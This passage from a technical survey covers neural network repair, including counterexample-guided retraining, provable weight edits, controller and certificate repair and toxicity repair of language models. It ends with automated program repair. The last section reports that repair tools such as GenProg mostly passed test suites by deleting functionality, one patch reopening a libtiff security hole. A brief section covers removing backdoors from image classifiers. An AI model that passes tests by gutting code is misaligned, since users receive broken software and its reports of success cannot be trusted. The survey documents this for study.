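Each counterexample adds a term to the training loss, weighted by μᵢ. The term is zero when the network is correct on that input and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. Each weight starts at 1 and doubles whenever a round of training fails to fix its counterexample. When the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the network. If the verifier finds one that the optimiser missed, training resumes, but the verifier usually has to run only once.

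The one-parameter model f(x) = θ − x, with the requirement f(x) ≥ 0, shows why the penalty weights have to grow. Suppose the original loss is |θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0, and the list of counterexamples contains x = 1. With penalty weight μ, the penalised loss is |θ| + μ · max(0, 1 − θ). When μ = 1, this loss equals 1 for every θ from 0 to 1, so training can stay at θ = 0. When μ = 2, it falls steadily from 2 at θ = 0 to its minimum of 1 at θ = 1, which gives the repaired model.

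Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared four tools on 36 ACAS Xu repair problems, with a limit of three hours each. The training data were not public, so the researchers measured accuracy by how often a repaired network gave the same advice as the original. SpecRepair repaired 28 networks with a median accuracy of 99.5%. The tool nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, repaired 29 and was much faster, but its median accuracy was 87.6%. DL2, which builds logical constraints into training, repaired 3. Goldberger and colleagues' method ran out of time on every problem.

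All the successes were on Property 2, which accounted for 33 of the 36 problems. The earlier *Reluplex* study had reported violations of this property as acceptable behaviour. No tool repaired the network that violated Property 7, the one that violated Property 8, or the one that had to satisfy five properties together. The results show that retraining can remove violations with little computation and few side effects, but on ACAS Xu they show this only for the property that arguably matters least for safety.

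Results on image classifiers depended on the task. When a digit classifier had to be robust around a single image, SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 cases and nRepair in 84. When it had to be robust around 25 images at once, SpecRepair succeeded in three of four cases and nRepair in none. On a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, DL2 succeeded in all 100 cases and SpecRepair in 88, but DL2 took about six times as long and left the networks less accurate.

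### Correcting the data and training again

A developer who still has the training data can also use counterexamples to build a new network. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin train a network, verify it, and turn each counterexample into a new training example by keeping the input and changing the output by the smallest amount that satisfies the property. In their illustration, the output must not be positive when the input is zero or less, but the network outputs 10 at −3, so the new example pairs −3 with 0. They then sample more points around the corrected example and keep those that satisfy the property. In the next round, they train a network with new random starting weights on the enlarged data set.

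They tested this on a data set about socially appropriate robot behaviour. A network receives 28 facts about a room, such as the distance to the nearest child, and scores how appropriate each of eight actions would be. The target scores are averages of human judgements. One property requires mopping the floor to score lowest when a child is within 0.6 metres. About 1.5% of the original examples violate this property, so the loop has to enforce it despite some conflicting data.

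All 15 combinations of network shape and learning rate satisfied the property after 16 to 65 rounds, and the error on test data hardly changed. A second property compares the network's scores in two scenes and requires that mopping near a person never score higher than mopping near an animal. Most combinations met it within about ten rounds. One took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its error rose from 0.06 to 0.161. Training usually took far longer than verification, the reverse of what Goldberger and colleagues found, but these networks had at most 100 hidden nodes, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

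The argument that program synthesis stops does not apply here, because it requires every new candidate to be right on all earlier counterexamples, but a network trained on corrected examples may still get some of them wrong. There are also infinitely many possible inputs. Zavatteri and colleagues argue from learning theory that their loop stops with high probability, since a large enough ReLU network can satisfy any achievable property of the kind they consider. But the loop never enlarges the network, and they leave a firm guarantee to future work.

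### Repair as robust optimisation

Boetius and colleagues examined when such loops must stop. They treat repair as a problem in robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best decision satisfying a constraint in every possible circumstance. Their formulation is

minimise J(θ) subject to f_Sat(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set.

J measures how badly the model performs its task. Each input contributes one constraint, so there are usually infinitely many constraints. The loop uses only the finite set of constraints from the counterexamples found so far. In each round, it minimises J under those constraints and then looks for the input that most violates the property.

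If this loop stops, its result is correct, and it is also optimal if each round finds a minimum of J under that round's constraints. Dropping constraints can only enlarge the set of permitted parameters. Suppose θ has the lowest J in the enlarged set, and the verifier then shows that θ satisfies all the original constraints. No repair can have a lower J, because every repair was in the enlarged set too. The same reasoning works for a local minimum, meaning a θ with no better parameters nearby. Practical retraining only approximates a minimum, so a network from SpecRepair is proven to satisfy the property but not to be the best repair.

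Whether the loop stops depends on the model, the input set and the counterexamples that the verifier returns. The first two rows of this table also apply only to linear requirements on the output.

| Model | Input set | Counterexamples | Must the loop stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Closed, bounded by flat faces | Worst | Yes |
| Linear classifier, single ReLU neuron | Box | Worst, chosen at a corner | Yes |
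| Neural network | Bounded | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst | No |
| Any, including linear regression | Even a simple interval | Any | No |

The two positive results rely on the geometry of the input box. A linear function on a box reaches its lowest value at a corner, and a box has finitely many corners (32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network). If the verifier returns a corner that is already on the list of counterexamples, the candidate must satisfy the specification at that corner, and since that corner is the worst input, the candidate satisfies it everywhere. A single ReLU neuron is not linear, but its output moves in only one direction as one input increases and the others stay fixed. One can therefore move from any worst input to a corner, changing one input at a time, without improving the output. In both cases, the finite set of corners plays the same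 role as the finite set of inputs in program synthesis.

Boetius and colleagues construct a small network with unbounded inputs on which the loop runs forever. A simplified version has one parameter, θ, and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x). The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real number x, and J is the first output. The best repair is θ = −1, which makes the first output always 1. But the loop starts by minimising J without constraints, which can give θ = 0. The sum is then 0 for every x ≥ 0, so all these inputs violate the requirement equally, and the verifier can return x = 0. Setting θ = 1 corrects this input and keeps J at its minimum of 0. The verifier can then return x = 1, the loop moves θ to 2, and so on. Each round fixes the latest counterexample but moves θ further from the valid repairs, which all have θ ≤ −1.

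This construction fails if the inputs are bounded. If x had to lie between 0 and 100, the same steps would reach θ = 101 within 101 rounds, and the property would then hold for every allowed input. The geometric argument does not settle the bounded case either, because a network's worst input can lie anywhere inside the box and can move as the parameters change. For example, ReLU(x − θ) + ReLU(θ − x) equals the distance between x and θ, so its lowest point is always at x = θ. The bounded case appears to be still open, and it matters most in practice because ordinary properties, such as those for ACAS Xu and image robustness, have bounded input sets.

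### Which counterexample the verifier returns

All these results except the one in the last row assume an optimal verifier, which always returns the worst counterexample. Early-exit verifiers, which are more common, stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues show how much this difference can matter with an example where the goal is to minimise |θ| while keeping f(x) = θ − x ≥ 0 for every input x from 0 to 1.

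The loop begins at θ = 0. An optimal verifier returns x = 1, where the output is −1. The θ of smallest absolute value that makes the output at x = 1 non-negative is θ = 1, and this single correction repairs the model for all inputs.

An early-exit verifier might instead return x = 1/6, which is a genuine counterexample, and the smallest correction is θ = 1/6. The verifier then returns 1/4, so θ moves to 1/4, and next it returns 3/10. In round N it returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2), which is a counterexample because it is always slightly above the current θ. After 98 rounds θ has reached only 0.49. It approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, and even at 1/2 the model would fail on half of its inputs.

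This sequence is deliberately unfavorable. A verifier that picked failing inputs at random would on average halve the distance between θ and 1 in each round. But θ would practically never equal 1 exactly, so the loop would still not stop.

Requiring a small margin solves the problem in this example. Suppose the correction step must make the output at least 0.0001 on every listed input, while the verifier still checks only that outputs are non-negative. Each round then raises θ by more than 0.0001, so the loop finishes within about 10,000 rounds, whichever counterexamples it receives. The drawback is that θ may end up slightly above 1.

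A similar argument works for neural networks with bounded inputs and parameters. Each later candidate has a satisfaction value of at least the margin at an input where an earlier candidate's value was negative, so their parameters must differ by some minimum amount. A bounded region has room for only finitely many sets of parameters that far apart, so the loop must stop, either with a repair or because no candidate meets the margin. The argument does not answer the open question, which concerns the loop without a margin, and with thousands of parameters its bound on the number of rounds is astronomically large. However, Boetius and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 in their SpecRepair experiments, which may partly explain why loops with early-exit verifiers stop in practice.

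### Speed in practice

To compare the two kinds of verifier, Boetius and colleagues modified one tool, ERAN, to either stop at the first counterexample (early-exit) or continue to the worst (optimal), and used SpecRepair's retraining with both. On 50 repair problems for a digit classifier and 34 for ACAS Xu, the optimal verifier needed fewer rounds more often than not. But finding the worst counterexample took so much longer that repair with the early-exit verifier usually finished first. On smaller networks, the choice rarely changed the total time by more than 30 seconds. These experiments give no sign that the problem the theorem identifies for early-exit verifiers is common.

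Falsifiers gave a better compromise. On the digit classifier, Boetius and colleagues first searched for counterexamples by following the network's gradient from ten random starting points, and called the verifier only when this search failed. This falsifier was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and sometimes found worse violations, so a repair could take fewer rounds and less time per round. The verifier often still had to supply a few more counterexamples before it could prove the property.

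For linear models, the theory leads to a method that needs no loop. Boetius and colleagues tested it on learned database indexes, in which a simple model predicts the position of a number in a sorted list of 190,000. Each property covers a short interval of inputs and limits how far the prediction may be above or below the true position. A linear model's worst input is always at an end of the interval, so two constraints for the upper limit and two for the lower replace infinitely many. Minimising the model's squared error under these constraints is a quadratic program, which existing software solves exactly.

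They compared this quadratic programming method with SpecRepair and with Ouroboros, which adds counterexamples to the training data and fits the model again. When predictions could be wrong by at most 100 positions, Ouroboros succeeded on 30% of the models, SpecRepair on 58% and quadratic programming on 72%. With a limit of 150 positions, the rates were 77%, 94% and 97%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the two loops, because Ouroboros could run for only five rounds and SpecRepair for two. Apart from a small margin for rounding, quadratic programming fails only if no linear model can satisfy the properties, so the 28% of models it failed on at the stricter limit could not be repaired without changing the form of the model or the requirement.

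## Changing a trained network's weights with a proof

Solving one optimisation problem can repair a linear model, because the model's output is linear in its parameters. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, but several methods restrict which weights may change, or how, so that the output is linear in the changes. A standard solver can then compute a repair, and the same calculation proves that the repair works on every input it covers.

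### What the smallest repair can break

The last layer is the easiest to repair, because usually no nonlinear function follows it. Suppose it receives two numbers, called features, from the layers before it and has the weights w = (1, −1). For an input with features (1, 2) it outputs 1 − 2 = −1, but the output should be at least 0. If a repair adds (δ₁, δ₂) to the weights, the output becomes −1 + δ₁ + 2δ₂. The repair with the smallest summed absolute size solves the linear program

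minimise |δ₁| + |δ₂| subject to δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 1.

Changing w₂ moves the output twice as far as changing w₁ by the same amount, so the solution is (0, 1/2). The weights become (1, −1/2) and the output becomes 0.

Another input has features (2, 3), and its output should stay at or below 0. The original weights correctly gave −1, but the repaired weights give 2 − 3/2 = 1/2. This loss of previously correct behaviour is called drawdown. Adding the constraint 2δ₁ + 3δ₂ ≤ 1 prevents it, and the smallest change that meets both constraints is (−1, 1). Its size is 2, four times that of the original repair. It also makes both weights zero, so the layer outputs 0 for every input and meets the two requirements with no margin. If both outputs must be at least 0.1 from zero on the required side, the smallest change is (−1.5, 1.3), which reverses the sign of both weights.

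A repair can also generalise, meaning that it corrects similar faulty inputs outside the repair list. Suppose inputs with features (1, 1.9) and (1, 2.1) should also have outputs of at least 0. The repair (0, 1/2) corrects the first by raising its output from −0.9 to 0.05, but it raises the second output only to −0.05, which is still faulty. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) measures drawdown as the fall in accuracy on inputs unlike the repaired ones, and generalisation as the rise in accuracy on similar inputs outside the repair list.

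### Separating activation from value

A weight in an earlier layer affects both the network's slope and the inputs at which ReLUs switch on or off. Consider a network with one hidden node that outputs ReLU(wx − 1). When w = 1, the output is 0 up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 1. These two stretches are linear regions, meaning sets of inputs on which the same ReLUs are on and the network computes a single linear function. Raising w to 2 doubles the slope and moves the boundary between the regions from x = 1 to x = 0.5. At x = 0.75, the output stays at 0 as w increases from 1 to 4/3, then starts to rise. In a large network, a weight change can switch many ReLUs in this way, and finding a repair is NP-hard even if only one layer may change.

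Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by giving the network two copies of its weights. The activation copy determines which nodes are on. The value copy computes the output, but takes the on-or-off state of each node from the activation copy. The copies start out identical, so this decoupled network initially computes the same function as the original. A repair changes only the value copy, so the boundaries between regions cannot move.

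In the example, the activation copy keeps w = 1, so the node is on exactly when x is above 1. If the weight in the value copy is v, the output at x = 2 is 2v − 1 for every v, even when 2v − 1 is negative. At any depth, the output for a fixed input is likewise linear in all the weights of any one layer of the value copy, so solving a linear program again gives the smallest repair of that layer.

The disadvantage of decoupling is that the repaired function can be discontinuous. When v = 2, the output is 0 just below x = 1 and 1 just above it. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) criticises decoupling for this, since an ordinary ReLU network is always continuous.

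### Guarantees for points, lines and planes

If the linear program for a finite list of inputs has a solution, the repaired network is correct on all of them, and the change to the chosen layer of the value copy is the smallest that works. Otherwise, no change to that layer works. The solver reaches one of these answers in polynomial time. The method also works for smooth activation functions, replacing each one in the value copy with its tangent at the current point.

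An ordinary repair may still exist after a negative answer. Suppose ReLU(wx − 1) must output at least 0.5 at x = 0.75. The node is off at that input, so the decoupled network outputs 0 for any v. In the original network, changing w to 2 gives exactly 0.5.

For ReLU networks, the method can also cover infinitely many inputs. The repaired network is still linear on each of the original regions. If the acceptable outputs form a convex set with flat faces, a linear function that is correct at the corners of a region is correct throughout it. Suppose the network ReLU(x − 1) must output between 0 and 0.5 for every x from 0 to 2. The regions run from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and x = 1 is checked once for each because the repaired output may jump there. If only the weight v on x may change, the second region requires v − 1 ≥ 0 at x = 1 and 2v − 1 ≤ 0.5 at x = 2, and no v satisfies both. If the bias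 may change too, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −0.5 satisfy every constraint, which proves the repair for the whole interval.

The input set can be any polytope (a convex shape with flat faces), but repair becomes impractical when its linear regions have too many corners in total. In a network with m nodes, an n-dimensional polytope may contain on the order of mⁿ linear regions. For the 300 hidden nodes of an ACAS Xu network, that is 90,000 for a plane and 2.4 trillion for the full five-dimensional input box. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repair only lines and planes. These can still be useful in networks with many inputs. For example, the line from a clear photograph to a foggy version is one-dimensional, however many pixels the photograph has.

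### Drawdown against fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the faulty inputs. They repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, on 752 photographs that such networks often get wrong. They repaired a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters on lines from clear digits to foggy ones, and the ACAS Xu network that violates Property 8 on ten planes of inputs. Drawdown and generalisation are in percentage points.

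| Network and repair set | Method | Drawdown | Generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, 752 photographs | Linear program, best layer | 5.3 | Not measured | 8 min |
| SqueezeNet, 752 photographs | Fine-tuning, two settings | 13.4 and 15.4 | Not measured | 153 and 82 min |
| Digit classifier, 100 lines | Linear program, second layer | 2.4 | 42.9 | 11 min |
| Digit classifier, 100 lines | Linear program, last layer | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
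| Digit classifier, 100 lines | Fine-tuning, two settings | 3.2 and 31.4 | 60.0 and 37.7 | 1.6 and 3.1 s |
| ACAS Xu, ten planes | Linear program, last layer | 0 | 94.7 | 21 s |
| ACAS Xu, ten planes | Fine-tuning | 11.9 | About 96 | Stopped after 78 min |

The comparison on SqueezeNet slightly favours the linear program, because the table gives its result for the layer with the least drawdown. With all 752 photographs, the solver found repairs for seven of the ten layers, proved that two could not be repaired, and ran out of time on the last. On the digit classifier, fine-tuning with a good learning rate generalised better and took under two seconds. But it gave no guarantee about the points between its samples, and it needs a learning rate, which the linear program does not. With a different rate, the network lost a third of its accuracy.

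The ACAS Xu result is much better than that of Goldberger and colleagues, whose method had fixed three inputs after several days. But the repaired network still violates Property 8, which covers a five-dimensional box and allows either of two advisories. A linear program cannot express this choice, so at each corner Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the network already preferred. The repaired network was correct on every point of the ten planes and on 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples, but wrong on the remaining 290.

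### Patches that act on one region

To limit drawdown, Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that acts on a single linear region. It first finds a linear correction p(x) that makes the output acceptable throughout the region while keeping the largest correction as small as possible. It then builds a support network g(x) that equals 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside.

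In their example, two inputs range from 0 to 1 and the output must lie between 0 and 2. On the only faulty region, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). The correction is p = −½x₁ − ½x₂, and the repaired network is

f(x) + ReLU(p(x) + g(x) − 1) − ReLU(−p(x) + g(x) − 1).

Inside the region, g = 1, so the two added terms combine to give p. Further away, g = 0, and both terms vanish because |p| never exceeds 1 here. In between, the patch shrinks to zero across a narrow strip, which keeps the function continuous.

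Fu and Li prove that the patch corrects the entire region, including faulty inputs nobody has found, and that a patch exists for any faulty input. The patch leaves regions that do not border the repaired one unchanged, and cannot make a correct neighbouring region incorrect. On their benchmarks, accuracy fell little or not at all. But a fault spread over many regions needs many patches, and each adds parameters.

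The altered structure can also make it harder to confirm that a repair worked. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) used REASSURE on a network that controls a car's speed behind another vehicle. The repair took 88 seconds, added 2,350 parameters and changed only 1.2% of the controller's behaviour. However, their verifier did not support the patched network's structure, so they could not certify that the car was now safe.

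### Repairs that keep the original architecture

Architecture-preserving repair produces an ordinary network of the same shape as the original. Tao and Thakur describe the best-known version, APRNN, in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). For each listed input, the method adds constraints that keep every ReLU in the repaired layers in a chosen state, normally its original one. It can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. With the states fixed, the output is linear in these parameters, so a linear program can find the repair.

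For ReLU(wx − 1) at x = 2, keeping the node on requires 2w − 1 > 0, and the output is then 2w − 1. At x = 0.75, keeping the node off requires 0.75w − 1 ≤ 0 and fixes the output at 0, so the linear program cannot raise it to 0.5. If the developer instead chooses the "on" state, the program finds the repair w = 2. An infeasible program therefore proves only that no repair exists for that choice of states, and the number of choices grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

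APRNN can handle polytopes as well as points. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) takes a different approach to whole regions, called PREPARED. The method computes bounds on the output as functions of the new parameters, then chooses parameters for which the bounds satisfy the property. For f(x) = θ − x on inputs from 0 to 1, the lower bound is θ − 1, so requiring it to be non-negative gives θ ≥ 1 without using any counterexamples. In a deep network the bounds are looser than the true range, so the method may miss some repairs. Tao and Thakur used it to make image classifiers and a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT provably robust around given inputs.

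A proof about the repaired inputs does not limit drawdown on other inputs. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used APRNN to repair two image classifiers, VGG13 and ResNet18, against adversarial examples. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by as much as 34%, though the team was comparing APRNN with its own competing method.

### Choosing neurons without a proof

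Heuristic methods lack the guarantee and try to find the neurons responsible for a fault. The tool IR selects influential neurons and corrects them by gradient descent, the usual training procedure. In the same tests on adversarial examples, it reduced accuracy by up to 14%. CARE selects neurons by causal analysis and then searches for better weights.

SHARPEN, a tool by Sun and colleagues, uses approximate Shapley values to choose which neurons to change. In game theory, a Shapley value is a participant's share of a joint result, calculated as what the participant adds, averaged over all possible groups of the others. SHARPEN estimates each neuron's contribution to an output in a faulty model and in a clean one, and selects the neurons whose contributions differ most. It then tries random changes to their weights, scores each change by how well it removes the fault and preserves accuracy,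 and concentrates the search around the best changes.

On VGG13, SHARPEN reduced the success rate of backdoor triggers by 98.7% on average, with an accuracy loss of about 1%. On ResNet18, it reduced the success rate almost to zero, and accuracy rose by 4.7%. Backdoor repairs took 80 seconds on average. A repair of the larger VGG16 took about three minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for CARE.

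These figures are better on drawdown than those of the provable methods, but they come from favourable conditions. To locate the backdoor, Sun and colleagues compared the attacked model with the same model before the attack, and a developer who had that earlier model could use it instead. Against adversarial examples, SHARPEN reduced the attack success rate by 95% on VGG13 and 99.8% on ResNet18. But the repair and test examples came from the same collection of successful attacks, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an attacker targeted the repaired network. Tramèr found the same weakness in many published detectors.

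### Repairing a controller against later consequences

The action that makes a collision inevitable may come many steps before it. A car that is already too close and too fast will hit the obstacle even if it brakes, so correcting only the last action does not help. ReachECO, the main contribution of Kresse and colleagues, looks for the earlier action that has to change. It works on controllers that divide all possible states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each:

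1. Starting from the permitted initial states, the software calculates a set of boxes that together contain every state the system could reach at each step.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, the software looks for a different action that avoids the danger. For every state that might follow this action, there must be a further safe action, and so on.
3. If it finds no such action, it goes back one time step and looks for a safe sequence one step longer.
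4. Different failures may call for different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for one assignment of actions that resolves all of them, preferring to stay close to the original controller.
5. The calculation of reachable states resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

A controller that ReachECO returns is provably safe for the number of steps checked, or forever if the set of reachable states stops growing. The procedure always stops because there are finitely many cells, actions and steps, though it may return "unknown". Whether counterexample-guided loops on ordinary neural networks always stop is still an open question. If the search tries every action and the calculated boxes allow some safe controller, ReachECO finds one. Kresse and colleagues say that searching this exhaustively is largely aspirational, and the guarantees also assume that the constraint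 solver never runs out of time.

On the car-following task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe forever. When it was given the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controllers' behaviour. When it was given only the definition of a collision and could change actions only to full braking, it took 19 seconds and changed about 13%. Alternating verification with fine-tuning also produced certified controllers, but changed at least 48% of their behaviour.

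In another task, a car-like vehicle showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the verifier could not certify its controller. After ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, the verifier certified the controller. The changes may have removed rare failures that the simulations missed, or only compensated for boxes larger than the true set of reachable states. All these systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the main remaining challenge.

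### Repairing a certificate after the environment changes

A controller can also lose its guarantee without any change to its weights, for instance when a new obstacle appears. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that come with a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. B must also satisfy B(next state) ≤ λB(current state) for some λ between 0 and 1. B therefore stays at most 0 from any starting state, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

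The method draws a box around the new obstacle and leaves the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it builds a local certificate from a neural network whose earlier layers come from an existing network. Only the last layer's weights are unknown, so the certificate's conditions are linear in them and a linear program can find suitable values. The program checks these conditions on a finite grid of states, with safety margins based on how quickly the functions can change between grid points.

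If the linear program succeeds, the controller does not change, and the repair is a new proof that its existing behaviour is safe. If it fails, the method also adjusts the controller inside the box. If that fails too, it retrains both the controller and the certificate there. A final check confirms that the two certificates are compatible wherever the system enters or leaves the box.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one at a time, to four small control problems, and their method restored a certificate every time. After the first repair, most obstacles needed only the linear program, and average times ranged from 11 to 85 seconds. The first obstacle in the pendulum problem required retraining inside the box and took more than 15 minutes. The controllers' average reward fell by 16.2% after all five obstacles.

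They report that the method was on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining from scratch, but this average covers only three cases, because full retraining did not succeed within its two-hour limit in the others. Their method was also faster than a shield, which overrides unsafe actions as they arise, because it repairs the network once for each obstacle instead of intervening on every run. In one problem with three obstacles, 200 runs took 96 seconds with their method and 573 seconds with a shield.

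### The largest repaired models

The last layer of a text classifier often has too few weights for a good repair. In a BERT classifier with two classes, it has only 2 × 768. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the layer before it, which has 768 × 768. A nonlinear function follows that layer, so *WARP* approximates its effect by a straight line, solves a quadratic program and repeats until the actual network is correct on every listed text.

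WARP corrected every adversarial text (roughly 50 to 110 per experiment) in four experiments on BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, and DistilBERT, a smaller version. On one sentiment task, accuracy on unseen attacks also rose from 22.3% to 69%, but accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 98.2% to 91.4%. On a task about logical implication, accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 99.2% to 83.8%. This happened even though the quadratic program protected hundreds of ordinary texts. Without that protection, accuracy fell almost to zero. WARP also certifies a radius within which each repaired label cannot change, but it measures the radius in the numbers that enter the repaired layer, so the radius does not show how many words an attacker could alter.

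The last layer of a generative language model offers more room for repair because it scores every token, or piece of text, that the model might produce next. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to repair toxic and biased text. It first finds the position in a generated text where a toxicity classifier's score passes a threshold, then tries up to 30 alternative tokens there and divides them into toxic and acceptable ones. A quadratic program finds a small change to the last layer that makes an acceptable token outscore the selected toxic ones by a fixed margin. The change also preserves the model's choices at certain positions in neutral texts and in texts already repaired. The constraints are exact because no nonlinear function follows this layer.

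FORGE was tested on five models with up to about 3 billion parameters, the largest being Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. As of late 2026, these appear to be the largest models whose outputs anyone has provably repaired. Repairing the models on a few dozen prompts reduced average toxicity by 71% to 90% on 1,886 other prompts. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6% to 20%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same prompts at least quintupled perplexity.

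The reduction on new prompts is an experimental result, because the proof covers only the repaired positions, each with exactly the text that preceded it. A different prompt produces different numbers at the last layer. A second guarantee, about whole texts, is weak. After each change, the software regenerates the text and undoes the change if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so with up to 15 changes per prompt, the guarantee would allow a total rise of 0.3. Both guarantees depend on the toxicity classifier being right.

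Hsu and colleagues call FORGE the first provable repair of generative language models. Tao and Thakur had already used ProGrad to edit Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models in 2025, but their constraints concerned gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input influences the output. In one example, they edited a model so that each word of a sentence had nearly the same importance as in a larger model. The edited model then classified the sentence's sentiment correctly, but the proof covered only the importance of the words.

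Stronger guarantees are available for much smaller networks. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) considers ReLU networks with a single hidden layer and edits such as setting one neuron's contribution to an output to zero. A solver then proves that, for every input in a continuous region, the edit removes the unwanted behaviour and preserves the behaviour the developer wants to keep.

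## Program repair: passing the tests and being right

The proofs for repaired networks depend on an exactly specified property, which developers of ordinary software seldom have. They usually have a test suite, a list of inputs with a check on each result. Automated program repair searches for a change to the source code that makes every test pass. This amounts to the counterexample-guided loop without its verifier, since nothing checks the changed program on inputs outside the list.

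### From a failing test to a patch

The function below should subtract a withdrawal from an account balance. If the account holds too little money, the function should return the balance unchanged.

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount >= balance:
        return balance
    return balance - amount
```

The comparison should be `>`, because customers may withdraw everything they have. Suppose the suite has two tests. `withdraw(100, 30)` should return 70, and it does. `withdraw(100, 100)` should return 0, but it returns 100. A typical repair tool goes through these steps:

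1. It runs the suite. The failing test is the evidence of a bug, and the passing test stands for behaviour to preserve.
2. It locates the fault by recording which statements each test executes. Only the failing test reaches `return balance`, so that statement is the most suspicious. Both tests execute the `if`, which comes next.
3. It edits the code at the suspicious places to produce candidate programs.
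4. It runs the whole suite on each candidate. A candidate that passes is a plausible patch.

One candidate deletes `return balance`. The function then always subtracts, so it returns 70 and 0 and passes both tests. But `withdraw(100, 500)` now returns −400. The patched function no longer prevents overdrafts, and the suite cannot distinguish this patch from the correct one because neither test withdraws more than the account holds.

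### Searching for an edit or solving for one

GenProg, the best-known early repair tool for C programs, searches for edits by imitating evolution. It deletes statements, or inserts and swaps statements copied from elsewhere in the same program. Candidates that pass more tests are more likely to survive and combine with others. Since GenProg edits whole statements, it could change `>=` to `>` in `withdraw` only if a statement elsewhere in the program already contained a suitable comparison.

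GenProg's evolutionary search also has little to guide it. Most bugs in its main benchmark came with a single failing test, so there was no intermediate score between the broken program and one that passes every test. A rival tool, RSRepair, tried edits at random and reportedly found patches faster.

Constraint-based repair replaces this trial and error with a calculation. The main examples are SemFix (2013) and Angelix (2016). These tools replace a suspicious expression with an unknown, work out which values of the unknown would make each test pass, and use a solver to find an expression that takes those values.

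In `withdraw`, let the unknown c stand for the condition after `if`. Both tests pass only if c is false, so the solver must find an expression that is false when the balance is 100 and the amount is 30 or 100. The correct condition, `amount > balance`, meets this requirement, but so does the constant `false`, which has the same effect as deleting the refusal. SemFix tries simple expressions first, which favours the constant. Angelix favours repairs close to the original code, and `>` is the only comparison operator that passes both tests if nothing else changes. Angelix can also treat several expressions as unknown at once, which lets it repair bugs that span more than one line.

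A third test, requiring `withdraw(100, 500)` to return 100, would force c to be true for that input and rule out the constant. It would still allow `amount > 100`, which wrongly refuses a withdrawal of 500 from a balance of 600. A solver can find a patch that random edits would miss, but its constraints come from the tests, so it guarantees only a plausible patch. In program synthesis, a verifier would supply the missing test input, but here a developer has to think of it.

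### The re-examination of GenProg

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues reran the published patches from GenProg, RSRepair and a related tool called AE, and examined by hand those that passed the tests. They also built Kali, which can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a branch one way or returning early from a function.

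| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | None before this study | 27 of 105 | 3 | Removes functionality by design |

GenProg had produced 414 patches for its 55 defects. Only 110 were plausible, and 5 were correct. (Of the 105 defects, 36 were really deliberate changes of functionality, which makes the task somewhat unfair to all four tools.)

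The other 304 patches failed the tests meant to screen them. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, whatever image it produced. For the PHP language, the test script was a PHP program, and GenProg's software ran it on the patched version of PHP. If the patch crashed PHP, the software could record a pass.

Most of the plausible patches simply deleted functionality. Often the test that exposed a defect was the only one that used the feature, so the tool could pass the suite by removing the code that the test exercised. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Several defects were wrongly coded checks, as in `withdraw`, and the tool removed the checks. In libtiff, this reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

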